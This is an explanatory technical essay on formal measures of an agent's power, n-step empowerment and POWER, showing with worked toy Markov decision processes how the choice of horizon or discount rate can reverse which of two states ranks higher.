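# How horizon length and discount rate reverse rankings of power

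## What do these measures of power count, and where does time enter?

Formal measures of power give each situation a number for how much an agent could do from there. An agent, in this literature, is anything that picks one action after another, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a game-playing program. The intuition is that money, health and freedom of movement help with nearly any goal, so people want them before knowing what they will use them for. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and expect most readers to say yes even if they have no bottle to open. They wanted a formula for this preference so that an artificial agent could choose sensibly without being given a task. AI safety researchers wanted one to study whether agents with very different goals would all tend to gather power.

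Two of the best-known formulas for power are n-step empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), and POWER, which comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) by Turner, Smith and colleagues. The capitals distinguish the formula from the ordinary word. Both formulas remain in use. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) builds on n-step empowerment, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats the two as related measures within one framework. Each formula contains a setting for time, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two situations.

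Power can be compared without choosing a horizon or discount rate. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from set inclusion, under which one position confers at least as much power as another if everything available from the second is also available from the first. This criterion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rank two positions if each offers something the other lacks. A numerical measure ranks every pair, but only after someone decides what to count and how far ahead to count it.

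### A small world

Both measures are defined in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as a loop. At each time step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, so a state must contain everything about the past that still matters. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function encodes a goal by giving some outcomes more reward than others, and Turner and colleagues' version assigns one number to each state.

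Take a household robot with five states, a relabelled piece of a world that Turner and colleagues analyse:

- Off. Every action leaves the robot switched off. A state that the agent can never leave is a terminal state.
- Kitchen and study. From either room the robot can stay put or cross to the other.
- Porch and ramp. From the porch the robot can stay or drive onto the ramp. The ramp is too steep to park on, so one step later the robot is back on the porch.

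Each action has only one possible result. "Go to the study and stay there" and "shuttle between porch and ramp" are both policies. Which one is best depends on the reward function, which the measures of power leave unspecified by design.

### Discounting

A reward function alone does not settle how to trade a small reward now against a large one later. Discounting does. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies a reward's weight by a number γ between 0 and 1, the discount rate, so that a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is worth

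R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) describe an agent with γ = 0 as "myopic" and one with γ near 1 as farsighted. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9, but only about 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, or roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. De Asis, Bennett and Sutton (2018), in *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning*, likewise describe γ as adjusting an agent's horizon of interest. The effective horizon is only approximate because discounting has no cut-off. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the first ten steps.

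"Discount rate" has different meanings in economics and reinforcement learning. In economics it works like an interest rate r, and a reward one period away has weight 1/(1+r), so a high rate means impatience. In reinforcement learning it usually means γ itself, so a high rate means patience. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to an economist's rate of about 5%, and a γ of 0.5 to a rate of 100%. Some papers, including *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoid the confusion by calling γ the discount factor.

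### Empowerment counts distinguishable results

Empowerment uses concepts from information theory. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about it in bits, and k equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ k. Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce. For a telegraph line, it is the most information the line can reliably carry.

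Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as such a line. The message going in is the agent's next n actions. The signal coming out is what the agent senses n steps later. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of that channel:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ), starting from s

where I is mutual information, A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the result, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. Because of that maximum, the number depends on what the agent could do. Its actual habits do not enter.

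In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to Eₙ(s) = log₂ k, where k is the number of final states the agent can reach. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Without randomness, none remains, so maximizing mutual information means making the final state as uncertain as possible. That uncertainty is at most log₂ k, and the agent attains this limit by taking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Salge and colleagues give this argument, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) restate it with a short proof in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

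At any horizon, the household robot has 0 bits of empowerment when off, because it can reach only one state (log₂ 1 = 0), and 1 bit in the kitchen or on the porch. On the ramp, it has 0 bits at n = 1, because it can only go to the porch, and 1 bit from n = 2 on.

The count includes only states the agent can occupy at exactly step n, not those it could only have passed through on the way. This distinction often makes no difference because the agent can wait. On an infinite square grid with four moves and a "do nothing" action, Klyubin and colleagues count 2n² + 2n + 1 reachable cells: 5 after one step (2.32 bits), 13 after two (3.70 bits) and 61 after five (5.93 bits). Without "do nothing", each move takes the agent to a cell of the opposite colour, as if the grid were a chessboard, and the count falls to (n+1)², or 36 cells after five steps.

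Counting reachable states gives the right measure of empowerment only in a deterministic world. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rooms the robot ends up in, whatever it does. The robot can reach both rooms, but its empowerment is zero because its actions carry no information about the result. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on their grid. When the agent could perceive the box, five-step empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. When it could not perceive the box, the value stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

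The standard definition of empowerment also assumes that the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and gets no feedback as it acts. This doesn't reduce empowerment in a deterministic world, but it can in a noisy one. Salge and colleagues report an example in which feedback raises empowerment.

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe the horizon, n, as the foresight of the measure, since only features of the world that the agent's actions can reach within n steps affect the score. They wanted a short horizon so that an organism could work out the measure from its immediate surroundings and get quick feedback about where it stands, which is the purpose of a stand-in for distant goals. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary.

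### Average optimal value counts how well goals go

Turner and colleagues start from goals. Pick a reward function, work out the best policy for it from state s, and record the discounted reward which that policy collects. Do the same for many reward functions and average the results:

V(s, γ) = average over R of the largest achievable R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, with s₀ = s

A state's average optimal value is the value of the best policy from that state for each goal, averaged over goals. This assumes the agent learns the goal before choosing a policy. If it had to choose the policy first, and goals favoured no state over any other, every state would score the same and options would be worthless.

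The average depends on the distribution of goals, which usually gives each state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, a single state is then worth 1/2, and the best of k states is worth k/(k+1). The largest of k draws falls below x only if all k do, which has probability xᵏ. The average of the largest draw is therefore the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1).

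One option is worth 1/2, two are worth 2/3, three 3/4, and ten 10/11. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the same progression depends on what an agent knows. From the starting state, an agent can end up in any of five terminal states, but reaching either of two of them requires one particular action hidden among an astronomical number of others. If only long-run average reward counts, an agent acting at random gets 1/2, one that has found the three easy destinations gets 3/4, and one that knows all five gets 5/6. The standard measure assumes an agent like the last, which always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues concede that this assumption can give odd results, because some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win.

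Assuming independent uniform rewards is convenient, but the results depend heavily on it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a thought experiment to challenge the broader practice of measuring power by counting options. It replaces a robot's single off state with a large network of connected states, each as harmless as counting sheep. Entering the network now counts as preserving a huge range of options, but a sensible agent would value those states about equally and would gain little from being able to choose among them. The objection seems right to me as a point about realism, because these measures depend on the assumed distribution of goals as well as on the world.

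### POWER

Turner and colleagues found two faults with average optimal value. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already stands, over which the agent has no control. And it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights themselves add up to more and more. Their final definition repairs both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [optimal value from s − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. The remaining steps have weights γ, γ² and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ divides by that total, so the result is a weighted average of the rewards at future steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and it converges to a finite value as γ approaches 1.

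For the household robot, Turner and colleagues' formulas give a POWER of 1/2 when off and 2/3 in the kitchen. On the porch it is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). The porch does worse than the kitchen because the robot cannot park on the ramp: if the ramp has the higher reward, the robot can collect it only every other step. Putting numbers into those formulas gives:

| γ | Effective horizon | Average optimal value: off | porch | kitchen | POWER: off | porch | kitchen |
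|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.79 | 6.50 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 66.5 | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.667 |

Average optimal value grows very large as γ rises, even for a robot that is switched off, while POWER does not. The two measures still rank the states in the same order in every row, and they always will under the usual assumption that every state's reward has the same average, 1/2. In that case, converting average optimal value to POWER subtracts the same amount from every state's value and multiplies the result by the same positive number, so the order changes in one measure whenever it changes in the other. The rankings can differ if the distribution gives some states a higher average reward than others.

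### Same world, different counts

Empowerment is the same for the porch and the kitchen because it measures only where the agent could be at one moment. POWER differs between them because it also depends on whether the agent could stay where it arrives. Going from 50 destinations to 100 always adds one bit of empowerment. If the agent can reach every destination in one step and stay, the same change raises POWER by only about 0.01, because the best of 50 random rewards is already close to 1.

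In noisy worlds, channel capacity and the average reward of the best available behaviour can rank two states in opposite orders, even with no change in any time setting. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two destinations with one from which it can aim at three but sometimes lands in the wrong one. Channel capacity is higher in the first state, while the average reward is higher in the second. They also prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to goals that treat all states alike, but their example shows that this bound does not determine which state ranks higher.

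*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives an example in which empowerment and the ability to achieve goals rank two situations in opposite orders. A person stands in a hub with a board of pixels and several adjoining rooms, and their goals are to enter particular rooms. Under one robot policy, the person can flip pixels but never enter a room. Under another, they can enter any room but can't flip pixels. With 3 rooms, 4 pixels and 5 time steps, empowerment measured over whole histories is about 11.6 bits under the first policy, where the person can achieve none of their goals, and 4 bits under the second, where they can achieve all of them.

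POWER gives the sensible answer in this case only after somebody specifies that the rooms are what matter. With independent uniform rewards on every state, each of the 16 patterns on the board is a possible goal, and at γ near 1 the pixel-flipper again has more POWER, about 16/17 compared with 4/5.

### Three settings for time

The horizon n is a parameter of the empowerment formula. Whoever computes the score chooses it, and the agent need not have plans or goals.

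The γ in POWER is also part of a formula, where it is the discount rate of the imagined optimal agents whose values are averaged. It cannot be converted exactly to empowerment's n. Ten-step empowerment depends only on the possible states at step ten, whereas POWER at γ = 0.9, with an effective horizon of ten, gives some weight to every future step and the most to the next one.

An agent's planning discount rate is a fact about that agent, and it can differ from the rate used to measure the agent's power. A robot may plan at γ = 0.9 while an engineer computes the POWER of its position at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues use a single γ for both, which suits their question about what optimal agents tend to do. It also explains why they object that empowerment ignores the agent's discount rate. Their objection is reasonable if a measure of power should match the agent's own patience, but that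 is a substantive assumption.

One agent can also use both settings. It could score each state by its three-step empowerment and then plan, at γ = 0.99, to collect as much of that score as possible. Ji and colleagues put a discount rate inside empowerment itself. They replace the fixed step n with a random stopping time, where the run ends with probability 1−γ after each step, and they replace the fixed action sequence with a policy that reacts to what happens. In their version, an empowerment-seeking agent plans with the same γ.

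### What counts as a reversal

Two states s and s′ undergo a ranking reversal if s scores strictly higher than s′ at one horizon or discount rate and strictly lower at another. The world, the measure and, for POWER, the distribution of goals must stay the same in both comparisons. A disagreement between empowerment and POWER is therefore not a reversal, and neither is a change caused by using a different distribution of goals.

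Both inequalities must be strict, so a tie that later breaks is not a reversal. At γ = 0, the porch and the kitchen both have POWER 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the porch's POWER falls towards 7/12 while the kitchen's stays at 2/3. Likewise, the ramp and the off state tie in one-step empowerment, and the ramp has higher empowerment from two steps on.

The crossing point is the value of γ or n at which two states tie and their order changes. A reversal in POWER must pass through such a tie, because POWER varies continuously with γ. Empowerment can reverse without a tie, because the horizon n takes only whole-number values. One state may have higher empowerment at n = 3 and the other at n = 4.

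## How can n-step empowerment rank two states differently at short and long horizons?

In a deterministic world, n-step empowerment depends only on how many different states the agent could be in at step n. As n grows, that number can rise, stay constant or fall, depending on the starting state. Two starting states can therefore swap ranks if one gives the agent more possible states after a few steps and the other gives it more after many steps.

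### A hub and a corridor

Suppose an agent has four actions and can start in one of two states. From the first, the hub, each action leads to a different terminal state. From the second, the start of a corridor, all four actions lead to the same next state. The corridor then forks at every step, with two actions leading left and two leading right. A duplicate action doesn't increase empowerment. The branches stay separate through step 5, when there are 16 possible endpoints, and at step 6 all 16 lead to the same terminal state.

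| Horizon n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States reachable from the hub | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Empowerment of the hub (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States reachable from the corridor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Empowerment of the corridor (bits) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Higher score | hub | hub | tie | corridor | corridor | hub |

The order changes twice. The first change, at n = 3, happens because the corridor's options take longer to appear but keep doubling. The second, between n = 5 and n = 6, happens because sixteen separate paths merge, so the agent's earlier choices no longer affect where it is.

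You can't predict the sixth column from the first five. With *a* actions, the number of reachable states can grow at most *a*-fold per step, but it can follow any sequence within that limit. You can build a world that produces a given sequence by putting the required number of states in each layer and connecting each layer to the next. You therefore can't infer the order of two states at horizon *n* + 1 from their order at every horizon up to *n*, because all the paths from the leading state might merge at the next step.

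Salge and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that something just past the horizon could completely change how central a position is. They suggest a longer horizon as a possible solution, but that requires more computation. With five actions there are 3,125 five-step sequences and nearly 10 million ten-step ones, and in a noisy world the calculation has to include all of them. Researchers therefore tend to keep n small. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, typically used three or five steps in their control experiments. At three steps the hub and the corridor tie, and at five the corridor has its largest lead, one step before it collapses.

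In the same paper, a simulated taxi drives around a 5 × 5 grid and can pick up a passenger waiting at one of four marked squares. Under three-step empowerment, the passenger raises the score of their own square and of squares up to two steps away. Beyond this cut-off, the passenger adds nothing to the score, because the taxi can't reach the passenger and make the pick-up within three actions.

Approximating a long horizon by chaining short ones can have the same problem. Salge and colleagues describe one such method, impoverished empowerment, which keeps a limited number of n-step action sequences, chosen to preserve as much empowerment as possible, and then extends them from their endpoints. Suppose the agent is at a junction, one step from the hub and one step from the start of the corridor. After two steps it could be in any of five states: the four terminal states beyond the hub, or the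 first state inside the corridor. If the method keeps four sequences, any four with different endpoints score 2 bits, so it may discard the one that enters the corridor. Its estimate then stays at 2 bits however far the sequences are extended, while the true six-step value is 4.3 bits.

### Rankings that alternate forever

The ranking of the hub and corridor stops changing after step 6, but the rankings of some other pairs of states never settle. For example, a boat might travel between two docks on the east bank of a river and four on the west. It must cross at every step, and it can choose any dock on the other side. A boat at the boatyard upstream can go to any of three moorings, but it can never leave the one it picks.

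From a west-bank dock, the boat can be at either of two docks after one step, any of four after two steps, either of two after three, and so on. The dock's empowerment is therefore 1 bit at odd horizons and 2 bits at even ones. The boatyard's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at every horizon. So the boatyard ranks higher whenever n is odd and the dock ranks higher whenever n is even, however long the horizon.

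Turner and colleagues use this kind of alternation as an argument against empowerment. In their example, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it has no limit as n grows. POWER, by contrast, always converges as γ approaches 1. With independent uniform rewards, it also ranks the boatyard above the west-bank dock at every discount rate. The boatyard's POWER is always 3/4, while the dock's is (2/3 + 4γ/5)/(1+γ), which rises from 2/3 towards 11/15. Turner and colleagues' argument works against the idea that empowerment approaches a true long-run value as the horizon grows. It has less force against someone who cares about a particular date. If the boat must be in position at step 8, the four docks available then are what matters.

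The alternation also appears in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), a paper about a different problem. Its example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent chooses to inspect the machine or play with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. In play mode, the agent's button presses control a digit on the display. After startup, observations alternate between the display and the alarm, and no button affects the alarm.

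In play mode, the agent's n-step empowerment then depends only on whether its observation n steps from now will come from the display, which gives 1 bit, or the alarm, which gives 0. At n = 1, a moment in play mode after an odd number of observations scores 1 bit, and one after an even number scores 0. At n = 2 the scores are reversed, and they swap again each time n increases by 1.

Viteri and colleagues prove that, for every n, the policies with the highest long-run average empowerment in this world are exactly those that always choose play at startup. The same holds for discounted totals. Changing n only changes when the agent collects its bits. The ranking of states can therefore change with n while the ranking of policies stays the same, although the alarm machine is unusually regular and this may not hold in other worlds.

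Varying the horizon can also fail to reveal a real difference between states. Turner and colleagues describe two states with equal empowerment at every n. Only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently, even though the same number of states is available from both at each step. Empowerment doesn't capture this difference because it is calculated for one time step at a time. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the capacity between policies and whole trajectories might fix this.

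Counting trajectories would also stop the boat's alternation, since the number of possible paths can't fall as the paths get longer. The ranking would still reverse once, because the west-bank dock has two possible paths after one step and eight after two, while the boatyard always has three.

### What a wait action changes

The boat's score rises and falls because the boat must keep moving. Salge and colleagues' mazes include a "do nothing" action, so n-step empowerment there counts every cell within n steps.

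Suppose the agent can wait in every state. If it can reach a state in n steps, it can also be there at step n + 1 by waiting, so the set of reachable states never shrinks. If one extra step adds nothing to the set, then every action from every state in the set leads back into it, and no later step will add anything either. In a world with N states, the set starts with one state and gains at least one per step until it stops growing, which must happen by step N − 1. Every score is fixed from then on, so two states can switch order only a finite number of times, all at horizons up to N − 1.

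Here are the hub and corridor again, now with waiting allowed:

| Horizon n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States reachable from the hub | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| States reachable from the corridor | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 33 |
| Higher score | hub | hub | corridor | corridor | corridor | corridor |

If the agent can wait, the first reversal still occurs because waiting does not bring the agent closer to the corridor's branches, although the reversal comes slightly earlier than before. The second reversal no longer occurs because the agent can stop before the merger at step 6.

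Waiting also ends the boat's alternation. If the boat can stay put anywhere, it can be at any of three docks after one step from the west bank, and at any of the six from the second step on. From the boatyard, the count is always four, so the order changes only once, between n = 1 and n = 2. A single dock where the boat can stay is enough. If it can wait only at one of the eastern docks, the counts from the west bank are 2, 5 and then 6 from the third step on, while the count from the boatyard is always three.

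This result holds only in a finite world. In an infinite one, the numbers of states reachable from two starting states can keep overtaking each other forever, if many new branches open up for whichever state is behind. Even in a finite world, the two states may end up tied. If each can be reached from the other, their reachable sets eventually become identical, which is why empowerment maps of connected mazes become uniform at very long horizons.

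Adding a wait action just to make the measure better behaved would be a mistake, because not every agent can hold its position. A parked robot can, but an aeroplane in flight or a company that has to pay its staff every month cannot. For agents that cannot hold their position, a count that includes waiting overstates what they can do.

### A reversal caused by noise

The reversals between the hub and corridor, and between the dock and boatyard, all come from changes in the number of reachable states. In a noisy world, the order can reverse even when those numbers stay the same. Jung and colleagues give a small numerical example of this, although they use it to make another point and don't mention the reversal.

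Their world has three states and two actions, A and D:

| Starting from | After action A | After action D |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 90% state 1, 10% state 2 | 80% state 2, 20% state 3 |
| State 2 | state 2 | state 3 |
| State 3 | state 3 | state 3 |

State 3 is terminal. Action A always keeps the agent in place in state 2, but fails to do so one time in ten in state 1.

Jung and colleagues compute empowerment for horizons of one to five steps. For comparison, they also compute the mutual information when every action sequence is equally likely. They report both after exponentiating them, which converts bits into an effective number of distinguishable outcomes, so 0 bits becomes 1 and 1 bit becomes 2.

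| Horizon n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, empowerment | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2, empowerment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3, empowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State 1, equal probabilities | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| State 2, equal probabilities | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 3, equal probabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State 2 has higher empowerment than state 1 at one step but lower empowerment at two steps. Counting reachable states would not show this reversal, because the count is three for state 1 and two for state 2 at every horizon.

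At one step, state 1 has lower empowerment than state 2, even though it has three possible outcomes and state 2 has only two. Both actions from state 1 can land the agent in state 2, so arriving there leaves some doubt about which action it took. From state 2, the two actions never lead to the same place, so the outcome always reveals which action it took.

A second step gives an agent that starts in state 1 a third plan. If it chooses A twice, it is still in state 1 with probability 81%. If it chooses D and then A, it is in state 2 with probability 80%. If it chooses D twice, it is certain to be in state 3, because even if the first D only takes it to state 2, the second takes it to state 3. The first two plans are unreliable, but the three together give it more empowerment than two perfectly reliable plans would. An agent that starts in state 2 gains no empowerment from the extra step,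 since it can still choose only between states 2 and 3.

After that, state 1's advantage shrinks. Staying there for n steps requires n successes in a row, which has probability 0.9ⁿ, or 59% at five steps. As n grows, the plan to stay in state 1 more often ends in state 2, which makes it harder to distinguish from the plan to go to state 2 on purpose. Beyond the table, the value is 2.008 at six steps, just over 2 at seven, and exactly 2 from eight steps on. By then, the plan to go to state 2 is no longer worth using, and the agent does best by choosing between always playing A, which never leads to state 3, and playing D twice, which always does. Those two plans are perfectly distinguishable, so state 1 ties with state 2.

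The slip in action A causes the reversal. If A always kept the agent in state 1, state 1 would score 2 at one step and about 2.53 at every longer horizon, so it would tie with state 2 at one step and rank higher after that.

The rows with equal probabilities show why Jung and colleagues prefer channel capacity, even though mutual information with fixed probabilities is easier to compute. The agent in state 2 has the same two options at every horizon, but its score under equal probabilities falls from 2 to 1.14 because 31 of the 32 five-step sequences contain at least one D and end in state 3. An agent that picks sequences at random almost always ends there, so its choice conveys very little information. Empowerment avoids this by giving half of the probability to the one remaining sequence, A five times. The same problem occurs in one step when an agent has 100 actions and 99 of them do the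 same thing. Equal probabilities then give about 0.05 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms, while empowerment gives 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

The reversal in the table also occurs with equal probabilities. State 2 is still ahead at one step and state 1 at two, so the reversal does not depend on the maximization in the definition of empowerment. But equal probabilities can also create reversals that empowerment does not have. For example, in a fourth state, A and D could have the same probabilities as in state 1 but lead to three new terminal states. Only the first action would matter there, so the fourth state would score about 1.7 at every horizon on either measure. Empowerment would rank state 2 above it at every horizon. With equal probabilities, state 2 would rank above it at two steps, with 1.75, and below it at three, with 1.45, although the agent's options in state 2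 have not changed.

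## How can changing the discount rate reverse a ranking by average optimal value?

Average optimal value, unlike n-step empowerment, counts rewards at every future step. Raising the discount rate γ shifts weight from early steps to later ones, so the ranking of two states can reverse if one gives the agent a better choice early and the other gives it a better choice later.

The examples below use independent uniform rewards unless they specify another distribution. With uniform rewards, average optimal value and POWER always give the same rankings, so the calculations use POWER, whose formulas are shorter. POWER weights the reward at step t by (1−γ)γᵗ⁻¹.

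### Two options now or five options later

State A leads to two terminal states. State B leads to a single passing state, which leads to five terminal states.

From A, the agent moves to the better of the two terminal states and collects its reward at every future step. The better of two uniform rewards averages 2/3, so A has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

From B, the agent has no choice at the first step. The passing state's reward averages 1/2 and has weight 1−γ. From the second step on, the agent is in the best of five terminal states, which averages 5/6, and those steps have a total weight of γ:

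POWER(B, γ) = (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 5/6 = 1/2 + γ/3

This equals 2/3 when γ = 1/2. A has more POWER below that crossing point and B has more above it.

| γ | Effective horizon | POWER: A | POWER: B | Average optimal value: A | Average optimal value: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 6.50 | 7.70 |
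| 0.99 | 100 | 0.667 | 0.830 | 66.5 | 82.7 |

The ranking by empowerment also reverses here. A has 1 bit at every horizon, while B has 0 bits at n = 1 and 2.32 bits from n = 2 on. But the size of the later choice affects the two measures differently. If B led to three terminal states instead of five, the empowerment ranking would still reverse between n = 1 and n = 2, whereas the crossing point for POWER would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

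### How the crossing point depends on the delay

Suppose that the agent must pass through d states, one after another, before it reaches B's five terminal states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work on POWER, gives a general formula for delays of this kind. The d steps without a choice have a combined weight of 1−γᵈ, and each is worth 1/2 on average. The remaining weight, γᵈ, goes to whatever POWER the agent has at the end of the corridor. For B that is 5/6, so

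POWER(B, γ) = (1−γᵈ) × 1/2 + γᵈ × 5/6 = 1/2 + γᵈ/3

B now ties with A when γᵈ = 1/2, or γ = 2^(−1/d). The ranking therefore reverses when the corridor is exactly as long as the discount rate's half-life, which is the number of steps it takes for a reward's weight to fall by half.

| Corridor length d | Crossing point | Effective horizon at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 3.4 |
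| 5 | 0.871 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 145 |

B needs an effective horizon longer than the corridor to overtake A. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, but the half-life is only 6.6. With a ten-step corridor, B has a POWER of about 0.616 and still trails A. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* describes the effective horizon as being "of order" 1/(1−γ), and that qualification matters here because, for long corridors, the effective horizon at the crossing point is about 1.44 times the delay.

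The exact match with the half-life is a feature of choosing two and five. If A leads to k terminal states (at least two) and B leads to a larger number m after d steps, the crossing point satisfies

γᵈ = (k−1)(m+1) / ((k+1)(m−1))

With k = 2, the right-hand side is 2/3 for m = 3 and 1/2 for m = 5, and it approaches 1/3 as m grows. B can't overtake A if the delay exceeds about 1.6 half-lives, however many terminal states B leads to, because even a certain reward of 1 would not make up for the wait. When both sets are large, one extra option is worth very little. For example, if A leads to ten terminal states and B leads to eleven after a single passing state, B ranks higher only when γ is above 0.982.

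The crossing point also depends on the assumed goals. If each state independently has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, A and the original B tie at about γ = 0.25. If the chance is 90%, they tie at about γ = 0.90. When good states are rare, five chances to find one are much better than two, and the agent loses little by waiting, but when good states are common, two chances are nearly always enough. Whether A or B ranks higher at γ = 0.6 therefore depends on what proportion of possible outcomes the agent is assumed to value.

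### A reversal without a change in behaviour

B overtakes A only because the discount rate changes the weight of each step in the measure. The agent behaves the same way at every discount rate. From A, it always goes to the better of the two terminal states, and from B, it always walks down the corridor and picks the best of the five.

For some goals, an agent's best policy changes with γ, which Turner calls an optimal policy shift. In a deterministic world, this can happen only if the agent may have to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The agent never faces that choice from A, where both options are available at once and last forever, or from B, where it has nothing to decide until all five options become available together.

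The optimal policy can also shift without reversing the ranking. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about the theorems on POWER, describes a person who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterward. If each career is a terminal state, college has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

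At trade school, the student gets the larger of U and Y. U is the reward of the third career, and Y is (1−γ) times the reward of college plus γ times the higher reward of the other two careers. When U is uniform, the larger of U and Y averages 1/2 plus half the average of Y². Y² averages 1/3 + γ²/6, so trade school has a POWER of 2/3 + γ²/12. This is higher than college's POWER at every γ above 0, so the order never reverses.

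The student's best plan can still change with γ. Suppose the third career is worth 0.6, college 0.1, and the better of the other careers 0.9. From trade school, the student should take the third career if γ is below 0.625 and go on to college if γ is above it. This change in plan affects trade school's POWER, but not whether trade school outranks college.

A low γ also reduces the weight an agent gives to later rewards without limiting how far ahead it can see. In the discussion under the same post, its author distinguishes the discount rate from a limit on how many steps ahead the agent can plan. At γ = 0.3, an agent at B still knows about all five terminal states and plans to reach the best one, but gives them a total weight of 0.3. An agent that could see only one step ahead wouldn't know about them, and raising its γ wouldn't help.

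### Two reversals between the same states

State C leads to one passing state, and then the agent chooses among five new states at each of the next nine steps. Its choice at one step doesn't affect which five are available later. After the ninth choice, every path leads to the same terminal state. For example, a person might have one compulsory term of study, then nine terms with a choice of five courses each, then the same job for life whatever they studied.

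Turner gives a formula that covers C. It applies when, at every step, all the states where the agent might be lead to the same next states, or else all of them are terminal. The agent can then take the best state available at each step without giving anything up later, so POWER is the weighted average, over all future steps, of the best reward available at each one. For C, that is 1/2 at step 1, 5/6 at steps 2 to 10, and 1/2 from step 11 on:

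POWER(C, γ) = 1/2 + (γ − γ¹⁰)/3

The term γ/3 is the gain from having five options from the second step on. The term γ¹⁰/3 removes that gain from the eleventh step on. A's POWER is still 2/3 at every discount rate.

| γ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER of C | 0.600 | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.684 | 0.617 | 0.529 |
| Higher score | A | A | C | C | A | A |

C ranks above A only at discount rates between about 0.50 and 0.92. At lower rates, C's choices come too late to matter much, and at higher rates, most of the weight falls on the terminal state, where the agent has no choice. An analyst who tried only γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99 would find A ahead both times and might conclude that A always ranks higher.

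More reversals are possible. Replacing C's terminal state with a corridor that reaches five terminal states at step 101 adds a term to the formula, which becomes 1/2 + (γ − γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁰⁰)/3. The first two crossing points barely move, and a third appears near γ = 0.992, above which C always ranks higher than A. More alternations between many and few options, each much longer than the one before, add more crossing points.

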